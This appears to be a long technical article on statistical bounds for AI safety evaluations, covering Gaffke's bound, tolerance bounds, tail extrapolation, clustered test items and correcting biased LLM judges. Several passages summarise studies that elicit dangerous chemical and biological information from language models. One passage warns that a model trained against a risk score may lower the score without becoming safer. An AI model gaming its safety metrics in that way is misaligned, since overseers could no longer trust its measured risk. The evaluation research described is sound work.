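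Ming and colleagues show that Gaffke's bound is never worse than the bound from betting with the best common stake chosen in hindsight. It is also never worse than the bound of Phan and colleagues, because their method takes the lowest average over a set of samples that includes the observed one, while Gaffke's uses only the observed sample. For pass-or-fail scores, Gaffke's bound equals the Clopper-Pearson bound, so an assessor can use one method for both graded and pass-or-fail scores.

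The title of Ming and colleagues' paper describes Gaffke's test as "inadmissible", meaning that another valid test exists which is never weaker and sometimes stronger. They construct such a test explicitly for two scores. With three or more, their improvement affects results only when the data contain rare coincidences, and they do not consider it a practical replacement. More usefully, they also show that the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the ordinary normal interval as the number of independent scores grows, so the guarantee adds almost no width in large samples.

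The proof appears in an eight-page preprint from July 2026, and a regulator might reasonably want it checked further. Numerical checks support it so far. In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Abraham (2026) computed the coverage for three-valued scores by listing every possible outcome, and found no case where it fell below the stated level. Abraham also published free software in Python and R that computes the bound in under a millisecond without simulation.

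### What the guarantee costs

The table gives each method's 95% lower bound for the 20 summaries and for a clean sample in which all 20 score 0.95.

| Method | 18 at 0.95, two at 0.20 | All 20 at 0.95 | Guaranteed for independent scores from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurer and Pontil | 0.28 | 0.50 | yes |
| Hoeffding | 0.60 | 0.68 | yes |
| Anderson | 0.62 | 0.70 | yes |
| Phan and colleagues, ranking by Anderson's bound | between 0.62 and 0.72 | between 0.70 and 0.82 | yes |
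| Betting, stake of 1 | 0.68 | 0.79 | yes |
| Betting, best common stake in hindsight | 0.70 | 0.82 | yes |
| Gaffke | 0.718 | 0.818 | yes |
| Student's t | 0.786 | 0.95 | no |

Until recently, developers had to choose between a t bound that might be wrong and a guaranteed bound that was almost useless. A developer whose summaries averaged 0.875 had little reason to accept a guaranteed claim of only 0.60. Gaffke's bound narrows the gap to about seven points, with a margin of 0.157 compared with 0.089 for the t bound.

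For scores like these, the guarantee requires about twice as many tests. If the developer scored 40 summaries and found 36 at 0.95 and four at 0.20, Gaffke's bound would be about 0.78, close to the t method's bound from 20 summaries.

Assuming only a known range often widens the interval less when scores have no long tail. Abraham compared two-sided 95% intervals on 3,321 different mixes of the scores 0, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the coverage for the worst mix and the average width over all mixes.

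| Method | Worst coverage, 10 tests | Worst coverage, 30 tests | Average width, 10 tests | Average width, 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Betting | 98.2% | 94.6% | 0.592 | 0.323 |
| Anderson | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Hoeffding | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Maurer and Pontil | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| Student's t | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.451 | 0.251 |

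The betting method's coverage falls below 95% at 30 tests only because Abraham had to approximate it. Gaffke's intervals are on average 5% to 7% wider than the t intervals. But the t method's worst coverage is very low, because its interval has zero width when every test gets the same score.

These worst cases would be artificial for ordinary classroom marks, but they are realistic for AI systems, which can produce a long run of good outputs with an occasional severe failure. A safety claim is supposed to guard against that pattern. Giving up seven points, or running 20 extra tests, is worthwhile to reduce an error rate that can exceed 36% to 5% if other people would suffer the consequences of a wrong claim. Gaffke's bound is therefore the best default for graded scores on a known range. The t and logit-t bounds remain reasonable for comparing prototypes, or if there is strong evidence that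 severe failures do not occur.

Such evidence can sometimes be used in the guaranteed bound. Suppose a separate mechanism checks every summary and replaces any that would score below 0.20 with a safe fallback that scores at least 0.20. The lowest possible score is then 0.20 instead of 0, so the assessor adds an extra score of 0.20 and the bound rises from 0.718 to 0.738. The developer has to establish this minimum from the design of the mechanism, not from the lowest score in the sample. The minimum also has to account for crashes and missing answers. If a crashed run is worth 0 to the user, the scale starts at 0, even if the lowest score on the grading sheet is higher.

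## Claims about the worst cases rather than the average

With Gaffke's bound, the developer of the medical summariser can claim an average score of at least 0.718. A doctor may still get a summary that leaves out a diagnosis, as two of the 20 tested summaries did. A system that is slightly flawed on every note can have the same average score as one that is excellent on most notes and dangerous on a few. If individual bad outputs cause the harm, the developer needs a claim about those outputs.

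The worst cases can be much worse than the average in real evaluations too. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, had a small language model continue 2,000 prompts and used a classifier to score each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.0027, but the worst tenth averaged 0.0206, more than seven times as high.

### Quantiles, tolerance bounds and the average of the worst share

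A quantile is the score that a given share of cases fall at or below. The 10% quantile of the 20 summaries is 0.20, because two of them score 0.20. A tolerance bound is a cautious estimate of a quantile. With a stated confidence, at least a stated share of all cases score at or above it. Engineers write 95/95 for a bound that covers 95% of cases with 95% confidence.

A tolerance bound does not show how bad the cases beyond it are, but the average over the worst share of cases does. Finance calls this average conditional value-at-risk or expected shortfall. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for low scores as the average over the lowest share t of cases. If many cases tie at the cut-off, the average includes only enough of them to make up t. The worst 10% of the 20 summaries average 0.20. The worst 20% average 0.575, because they include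 two summaries at 0.20 and two at 0.95.

### A tolerance bound from the ordered scores

The simplest tolerance bound is the lowest score in the sample, just as the largest of 29 costs gave an upper bound on the 90th percentile. To see what share of cases it covers, let q be the score that a share β of all notes exceed. The claim that at least a share β of notes reach the lowest observed score is wrong only if that lowest score is above q. For that to happen, all n scores must be above q, and the probability of this is β^n if the scores are independent. Setting β^n to 0.05 gives

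β = 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 scores, β is 0.861, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at least 86% of notes will get a summary scoring 0.20 or more. This holds for any shape of distribution, and tied scores only make the claim more cautious. To cover 95% of notes, the developer needs 59 scores, as in the zero-failure rule, which comes from the same equation.

One crashed run can drag the lowest score down to 0, so a developer with more tests may prefer to use the second lowest. That claim is wrong if at most one of the n scores falls below q, which has probability

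β^n + n(1 − β)β^(n − 1)

For β = 0.95, this drops to 5% at 93 scores. The third lowest score needs 124.

The third lowest of the 20 summaries scores 0.95, and the same calculation gives a share of about 72%. The test therefore supports either a claim that 86% of notes score at least 0.20 or a claim that 72% score at least 0.95. The developer has to specify in the plan which ordered score to use. If the requirement sets a minimum acceptable score, it is simpler to count the summaries that reach it and use the exact pass-or-fail bound.

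### Wilks's method in nuclear engineering, and strength values for materials

Samuel Wilks published this method in 1941, and nuclear engineers now use it to analyse simulated accidents. They run a computer model of the reactor 59 times with randomly varied inputs and take the highest result, such as a peak temperature, as a 95/95 upper limit. According to *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, the method is popular because it is simple and fits established regulatory frameworks. Aircraft designers use tolerance bounds for material strength. At 95% confidence, a "B-basis" strength is one that at least 90% of specimens exceed, and an "A-basis" strength is one that at least 99% exceed. Without assuming a distribution, designers need at least 29 specimens for a B-basis value and 299 for an A-basis value.

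The bound is often very cautious. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a quantity whose true 95th percentile was 1.645. The limit from 59 runs was 2.313, about 41% too high. Using so few runs causes this overshoot, because the highest of 59 results lies on average at about the 98th percentile.

Pal and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that an engineer who repeats the whole procedure may well get a higher limit. A second set of 59 runs has an even chance of producing a higher maximum than the first. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns the 95th percentile and not the highest possible temperature, but this is a good reason not to present a tolerance bound as a worst case. If a hospital processes 10,000 notes a day, a correct 95/95 bound still allows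 up to 500 summaries a day to score below it.

### Why the normal tolerance bound gets worse with more data

The textbook alternative assumes that individual scores follow a normal distribution. The lower 95/95 bound is then

L = x̄ − k × s

where k comes from a standard table and is 2.396 for 20 scores. If the developer knew the true mean and standard deviation, k would be 1.645, and the rest allows for having to estimate them. For the summaries, L is 0.875 − 2.396 × 0.231, or 0.32.

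The developer would then be claiming that at least 95% of notes score 0.32 or more, although 10% of the tested summaries scored 0.20. The data do not disprove this claim, because if exactly 5% of notes scored that low, a sample of 20 would contain two or more of them about 26% of the time. But the data cannot support the claim with 95% confidence either.

More tests would not help. If the mix of scores stayed the same, k would fall towards 1.645 and the bound would rise towards 0.50, while one note in ten would still score 0.20. A larger sample eventually makes the t bound reliable because that bound concerns an average, but it does not change the distribution of individual scores. A wrong assumption about the shape of that distribution therefore undermines a claim about the worst cases more than a claim about the average, so the ordered scores are the safer basis for claims about the worst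 cases.

### Bounding the average of the worst cases

An assessor can bound the average of the lowest share t of scores by using a band around the sample's distribution, as Anderson's bound does. Budde and colleagues set the band's width with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which gives √(ln 20 / (2n)) for a one-sided band at 95% confidence. As before, the assessor moves a share of the weight equal to this width from the highest scores to the lowest possible score, but then averages only the lowest share t of the altered distribution.

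If the band contains the true distribution, the altered distribution has at least as many low scores as the true one, whatever cut-off defines "low". The average score in its worst share is therefore no higher than the average in the true distribution's worst share.

With 20 summaries, the bound for the worst tenth is 0, which is useless. The exact band moves 26.5% of the weight to a score of 0, so the worst tenth is all zeros. By the formula above, the bound stays at 0 until there are 150 tests for the worst tenth, or about 600 for the worst 5%. If the developer tested 1,000 summaries and found the same mix, the bound for the worst tenth would be 0.12, compared with an observed 0.20.

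Budde and colleagues show the same difficulty in a simulated random process. From 100 runs, their interval for the 30% quantile was 9 to 11, while their interval for the average of the lowest 30% was 4.56 to 10.14, around an estimate of 8.90. With 1,000 runs, the interval for the average narrowed to 7.28 to 9.21. This average is harder to bound because it depends on how low the lowest scores go.

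In Zhou's toxicity scores for a language model, higher is worse, so the band moves weight from the lowest scores to a score of 1. With 2,000 continuations, it moves 2.7% of the weight, and the upper bound on the average of the worst tenth is about 0.29, which is 14 times the observed value of 0.0206.

For these scores, a cruder argument gives a much better bound. The worst tenth cannot contribute more toxicity than all the continuations together, so its average is at most ten times the overall average. Multiplying Gaffke's upper bound on the overall average by ten gives a bound between about 0.04 and 0.06, depending on the individual scores.

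*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) replaces the even-width band with one built from a statistical test that concentrates its power on the worst cases. It derives bounds on quantiles and on the average over the worst share of cases. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses such bounds to choose prompts for language models. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) notes that the 2022 method often overestimates the risk and that later methods give tighter bounds.

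### Extrapolating beyond the tests

A widely used system can encounter cases far rarer than any of these methods can cover. A tolerance bound that covers all but one case in 100,000 requires about 300,000 tests. Extreme value theory can work with fewer tests by assuming that the pattern in the worst observed scores continues beyond them.

In the standard method, the assessor picks a high threshold u and looks only at the harm scores above it. For a wide class of distributions, if u is high enough, the share of these scores that exceed u by more than y is approximately

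(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale σ sets how spread out the excesses are, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0 the tail falls off exponentially. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means that scores have a maximum. The assessor estimates σ and ξ from the excesses, then multiplies the fitted probability by the share of scores above u to get the probability that a score exceeds any given level above u. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing u, because a lower threshold leaves more scores to fit but the formula may not describe the tail well there.

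The forecast is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 5% of scores exceed the threshold and σ is 1. The score that one case in 100,000 exceeds is 4.1 above the threshold if ξ is −0.2, 8.5 above it if ξ is 0, and 22.5 above it if ξ is 0.2. Zhou gives the standard error of an estimated ξ as roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. With 1,000 tests, k is 50 and the standard error is about 0.14, so the data are barely enough to distinguish these three tails.

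Zhou's experiments show how such estimates can mislead. In the pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, so the effect almost disappeared. Even those values were an artefact of the scale, because toxicity scores cannot exceed 1 and some cluster just below it. When Zhou converted the scores to logits, which have no maximum, ξ was close to zero or slightly negative for all four models in the study. Zhou recommends fixing the sample size, the threshold and the checks in advance, and calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes at least 1,570 excesses per model, or about 30,000 prompts.

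### Forecasting a model's worst responses

The best-known use of extrapolation for language models is in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to predict from a small test whether any of a much larger number of queries would draw out harmful information. Checking only whether a single response is harmful reveals little when nearly every response is harmless. They therefore measured each query's elicitation probability p, which can be tiny without being zero and is the chance that a response to that query shows the behaviour.

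The method converts each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). It takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 10,000 or 100,000 should exceed. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 6.6%. The score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in queries, so the line predicts about 19% for one query in 10,000 and 37% for one in 100,000.

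To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They split the queries at random into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the highest probability in the deployment set. They repeated this for two Claude models and their base versions. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to all the evaluation queries instead of a line to the top ten.

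| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a set probability, average error (1,000 queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, average error (1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so 1.7 means a factor of about 50. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average error for the highest probability fell to about 1.3. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, which implies that the rest missed by a factor of more than 100 on average. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is usually very small. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full responses and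 checked for a key term. The average error in that test was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5.

The line is clearly better than the log-normal curve, but its forecasts were too low about a third of the time, too often to serve as 95% upper bounds, which may be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They also acknowledge that they did not study what happens when the kind of query changes between evaluation and deployment, and that their deployment sets were at most about a thousand times larger than their evaluation sets. A forecast for billions of queries relies on the line continuing much further than anyone has checked.

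### Where the straight line fails

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on 85,601 toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

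These factors come from forecasts that used only 44 prompts, fewer than half the number in the original study's smallest evaluation set, and the table of results shows the least favourable deployment size for each model. On some other measures, the method erred in the opposite direction. When it used 5,000 prompts to forecast the longest response and the highest toxicity score among 50,000 prompts, the forecasts were too high on average. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that those scores level off near a maximum while the line continues past it.

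They trace the errors to the assumptions that the tail stays straight on the chosen scale and that the evaluation set contains the kinds of input that produce the worst results. A larger evaluation set makes the second assumption more likely to hold but does not guarantee it. A kind of prompt that makes up one in 1,000 is missing from about 37% of random sets of 1,000. Fitting a better curve cannot solve this problem, because the remaining prompts can fall exactly on a line without providing any information about the missing kind.

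Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. On the WildChat prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. An earlier version reduced the models' replies to asterisks, which improved the forecasts but ruined the models. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, so the developer should check the model with measurements not used in the training.

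A developer who extrapolates can at least test the forecast on held-out data. They fit the tail to a small random part of the results, predict the worst score in the rest, and repeat this with many random splits. If the predictions are too low by a factor of 20 or more in 5% of splits, multiplying the final forecast by 20 is a reasonable minimum allowance. This check can't test forecasts for more cases than the data contains, so the allowance for a larger deployment should be bigger.

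### Making rare failures common enough to count

Evaluators can also avoid extrapolation by making severe failures more frequent in the test and correcting for this afterwards. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to create a less safe version, samples responses from it, and reweights each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses similar reweighting on simple mathematics problems. It found failure rates of 0.025% for one model and 0.061% for another on the same type of problem, a difference that an ordinary test of a few hundred questions would miss.

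In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in steps. They run an initial set of prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, generate similar prompts from them, and repeat. If each step keeps the worst 10%, four steps reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of excessively long responses and similar faults. However, the starting prompts are artificial strings built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues say the probabilities can be used to compare models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

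Schwarzer and Niekum add that such methods deliberately provoke many failures, which may itself be dangerous if the failures are severe enough. When a hazardous agent has access to real systems, extrapolating from milder results may be the only acceptable choice.

Whichever method produces the forecast, the developer can compare it with what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) proposes stating expected rates of misbehaviour beforehand so that others can check them against actual use. If other people will rely on a forecast for their safety, the scoring should penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure that can do this.

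## Test items that are not independent, and graders that err

The bounds in the previous sections assume that test results are independent and that the grader scored each one correctly. Many evaluations meet neither condition, because writing ten questions about one document takes less work than finding ten documents, and a language model grades answers faster than an expert does.

### How much a group of related items is worth

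Suppose a developer asks a system 200 questions, ten about each of 20 documents, and the system answers 188 correctly. It makes no errors on 16 documents, and 1, 2, 4 and 5 errors on the other four. If the 200 results were independent, the exact 95% lower bound on the success rate would be 90.5%. But nine of the 12 errors come from two documents, so the test provides less information about new documents than 200 independent results would.

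The loss depends on the number m of items in each group and the correlation r between results in the same group. At r = 0, one result carries no information about the others, and at r = 1, all the results in a group are the same. The variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

Suppose results come in groups of m, and any two results in the same group have correlation r. The variance of the average score is then 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the results were independent, because each result has m − 1 partners in its group and each partner adds r times the variance of a single result. This multiplier is called the design effect, and dividing the number of results by it gives the effective sample size. With groups of ten and r = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 200 questions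 give an estimate about as precise as one from 54 independent questions.

Asking more questions about the same documents adds little to the effective sample size. Going from 10 to 100 questions on each of the 20 documents, or from 200 to 2,000 in total, raises it only from 54 to 65. It can't exceed the number of documents divided by r, which is 67 here. Spreading the original 200 questions over 40 documents would raise it to 91. Dividing the questions unevenly lowers the effective sample size, to about 11 if one document has 105 of the 200 questions and the other 19 have five each.

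The developer has to estimate r, usually from the same results. The spread of errors across the 20 documents suggests that r is about 0.29, but 20 documents give only a rough estimate. If r is really 0.5, the effective sample size is 36.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on three public benchmarks using Anthropic's models. For each benchmark, he compared the usual standard error with one that allows for groups of related items. The design effect is the square of the second divided by the first, and the last column is calculated from it.

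| Benchmark | What forms a group | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | questions on one passage | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | questions on one passage | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | one maths problem in ten languages | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |

MGSM's ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the example is realistic. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is only about a third as large.

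Variants of one task and repeated runs of one question also form groups. The right grouping is not always obvious. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, recommends grouping by the unit of randomization, which is whatever the evaluator picked at random. If a developer picks four hospitals at random and takes five documents from each, each hospital is a group, so the 20 documents form four groups.

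### Clustered errors, Bayesian models and group averages

Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which social scientists have used for many years. It adds a term to the ordinary squared standard error SE₀² for every pair of results in the same group:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are two different scores from one group, s̄ is the overall average and n is the number of scores. The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If a system does badly on a whole document, the products for that document are positive, which increases the standard error. For the 188 correct answers, the standard error rises from 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points, and the normal lower bound falls from 91.2% to 88.9%.

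This approach works well for a benchmark with hundreds of groups. It is less reliable with 20, because it relies on the normal approximation and estimates the spread from only 20 group totals. Like the plain normal bound, it gives no margin when every answer is correct.

Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered intervals in a simulation. They gave each simulated system an overall accuracy θ and drew a separate accuracy for each group from the distribution Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)). A larger d makes the groups' accuracies more alike and lowers the correlation within a group, which is 1/(1 + d). They also drew d at random, which makes the correlation about 0.6 on average, well above that of MGSM.

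Neither the plain nor the clustered normal intervals reached their stated coverage when there were few questions. The exact and Wilson intervals also failed, because they treat every question as independent. Only a Bayesian interval that models the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

That Bayesian method takes about ten lines of code. It draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior, weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of correct answers in every group, and resamples the pairs using those weights. The lower bound is the 5th percentile of the resampled values of θ, which is about 83% for the 20 documents.

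The simulation favoured this method because it generated the data from the same model that the method uses. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with other distributions of θ, and the Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated coverage, but they did not vary the distribution of d. The model also assumes that group accuracies follow a beta distribution, and a developer with 20 documents has little chance of noticing if they don't.

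The simplest remedy is to treat each document's average as a single score. The developer then has 20 independent scores between 0 and 1, and Gaffke's bound gives a lower bound of about 80% without any assumption about r or the distribution. The claim is then about the average over documents, where each document counts equally regardless of how many questions it has.

| Method | 95% lower bound for 188 of 200 |
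|---|---|
| Exact, ignoring the documents | 90.5% |
| Clustered normal | 88.9% |
| Student's t on the 20 document averages | 88.5% |
| Exact, with an effective sample size of 54 | about 86% |
| Bayesian model with groups | about 83% |
| Gaffke's bound on the 20 document averages | about 80% |

Gaffke's bound remains the best default for a claim that protects other people, although it seems severe for a system that got 94% right. It is more than ten points below the bound that ignores the documents, but a sample this small can miss a severe failure entirely, as with the 20 summaries. Even 200 correct answers would give a bound of only 86.1%. The Bayesian bound is a reasonable alternative if earlier tests with many more groups support its assumptions about how groups vary. The clustered standard error is best kept for large benchmarks.

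### This set of tasks or all such tasks

Language models usually answer with some randomness, so they may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If a developer runs 50 tasks eight times each, the 400 results could support a claim about those 50 tasks or about all tasks of the same kind. NIST calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the wider population "generalized accuracy".

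Miller splits the variance of an average over n tasks into two parts. If each task has K runs, the variance is

(V + W/K)/n

V is the variance between tasks in their true success rates, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only W's contribution to the total variance, whereas more tasks reduce both contributions. In Miller's example, true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes W twice as large as V. Two runs per task then cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

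Repeated runs seem to reduce variance less on real tasks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Yongxi Zhou (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems with two prompts and five runs each. Even unlimited runs would have reduced the variance by a factor of only 1.34 for the median model and 1.71 at most, narrowing a confidence interval by 14% and 23% respectively. The factor is small when a given model nearly always solves or nearly always fails each of most problems.

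Treating every run as an independent test gave the wrong interval for both claims. For new problems, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been, because repeated runs of one problem add no evidence about other problems. For the fixed set, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because it treated differences in difficulty between the problems as chance variation. To support a claim about new tasks, the developer should average the runs of each task and apply a bound to those averages. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that implements Miller's methods, treats repeated answers as groups, but its clustered standard errors have the same weakness when there are few tasks.

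Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero also removes the variation between runs, but Miller advises against it. A lower temperature makes the model choose its most likely answer more often, so the developer is testing a different system from the one people will use. It can also increase V, the variance between tasks. In a true-or-false test where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a temperature of zero turns each rate into 0 or 1 and triples V.

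### Spending a fixed budget on tasks and repeats

The best number of runs per task depends on what tasks and runs cost. If a new task costs c_p and a run costs c_g, Zhou shows that the precision of a claim about new tasks is highest for a given budget when the number of runs per task is

R = √(W c_p / (V c_g))

For the median model, W/V is 0.34. If writing and checking a new task costs as much as 100 runs, the best number of runs per task is about six, but three give a variance only about 2% higher for the same money. Zhou concludes that the main reason to repeat tasks is to learn how large V and W are, which takes two or three runs per task. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks with AI judges, also uses three runs, because noise cannot be measured from single runs.

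Developers can gain more from repeated runs when the claim covers only a fixed set of tasks. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) gives more runs to the less predictable tasks. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so a task that the system passes half the time needs more runs than one it passes 98% of the time. The ideal split is proportional to the standard deviations, which are 0.5 and 0.14 here, so the first task gets about 3.6 runs for every run of the second. The evaluator doesn't know the pass rates in advance, so the method predicts them from a pilot. With budgets of 8 to 64 runs per task, it reduced the variance of the benchmark's mean score by an average of 12.8% to 33.6%, compared with giving every task the same number of runs.

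*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs to justify a narrower interval. It estimates the average over 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, 4,400 results in all, on a budget of 1,100 runs. The method runs every task once, runs 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, and counts how often the two runs of a task disagree.

The second runs matter because a single run per task can't show how much of the observed average is luck. The average is exactly right if each task always passes or always fails, but partly luck if every task passes two of its five runs. The results look the same in both cases, so a valid interval has to allow for both. If the second runs nearly always agree with the first, the evaluator can rule out most of the luck.

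In a replay of recorded results from 16 model configurations, this method gave narrower intervals than a random choice of 1,100 results for 15 of the configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. To reach an average width of four points, the median configuration needed 1,100 results with this method and 1,760 with random sampling. The method did much worse on AI agents with up to two attempts per run, where its intervals were narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons. When it skipped some tasks to allow more repeats, its intervals were typically about 30% wider than those from random sampling.

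Cheng and colleagues warn against treating these efficiency figures as safety guarantees, and the fixed target is another reason for caution. If a system solved 70% of the 880 tasks and every run of a task gave the same result, the 4,400 results would give the exact score for the fixed set, but a two-sided 95% interval for new tasks of the same kind would still be about six points wide. The same limit applies to research on how few tasks an evaluation needs. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays completed benchmark records in different orders and states that this does not estimate performance on future tasks. A safety claim about future use therefore needs the wider interval, which only testing more tasks can narrow substantially.

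### When a language model is the judge

Adding more tasks does not correct a grader's bias. Suppose a language model grades a system's answers and passes 95% of them, but experts would pass only 90%. With 500 answers, the exact lower bound calculated from the model's grades is about 93%. With 5,000, it rises to about 94.5%, further above the experts' 90%.

A judge can also be biased towards one system, for example because it prefers that system's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* divides the variation in scores into components for systems, items, judges and their combinations. Adding items does not reduce the component for a judge's bias towards a particular system; only adding judges does. But more judges help only to the extent that their biases differ. If every judge prefers longer answers, averaging their scores leaves that bias in place.

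Developers often check a judge by measuring its agreement with people on a small sample, and then treat its scores as if they were human scores. Arawjo tested this practice with simulated biased judges, counting how often a statistical test reported a difference between systems that were in fact equally good. The intended rate was 5%. For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range that researchers often describe as "almost perfect". They returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 still came with a false-positive rate of about 37%. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as the maximum.)

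A likely explanation is that a judge with high agreement makes few random errors, so even a small systematic bias produces a statistically significant difference. Unbiased judges in the same simulations did not cause extra false positives. High agreement is therefore not harmful in itself, but it doesn't show that a judge is unbiased.

The problem also occurs with real judges. Arawjo used six language models to score 860 student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics. The models' average score agreed well with the raters' scores (weighted kappa of 0.66), but a standard test on the models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points. This bias remained even though the six models came from different providers.

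### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's average error and subtract it. This works for any kind of bias in the judge, even if the cause is unknown.

Suppose a system produces 1,100 answers and the judge marks them all. The developer picks 100 at random for experts to mark as well, with these results:

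| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 89 | 6 |
| Judge fails | 1 | 4 |

On these 100 answers, the judge passes 95 and the experts pass 90, so the judge's pass rate is five percentage points too high. On the other 1,000 answers, the judge passes 95%. Subtracting the five points gives a corrected estimate of 90%.

The margin has to cover chance in both numbers. The judge's marks on the 1,000 answers have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. The error on each labelled answer is −1 in six cases, +1 in one case and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.0675. The standard error is therefore

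√(0.0475/1,000 + 0.0675/100) = 0.027

The normal 95% lower bound is 90% − 1.645 × 2.7%, or about 85.6%. A bound based only on the judge's marks for the 1,000 answers would be 93.7%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels, so collecting more of the judge's marks would barely reduce it.

A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. In the example, the best weight is about 0.67 and raises the bound only to 85.8%.

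### What the judge adds to the human labels

Arawjo expresses the benefit as an effective number of human labels:

N_eff = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here n is the number of labelled items, N is the total number of items, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. In the example, the judge agrees with the experts on 93 answers out of 100, but ρ² is only 0.29, because nearly all the answers pass and the judge misses most of the failures. With the judge's scores added, the 100 human labels give about as precise an estimate as 135 human labels would alone.

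In Arawjo's simulations, using a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 had the same effect as having about 1.5 times as many human labels, and a ρ² of 0.6 the same effect as having about 2.3 times as many. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and advises against it below 0.2. At 0.4, a developer with 30 human labels and 300 judged items gains the equivalent of only 17 more human labels.

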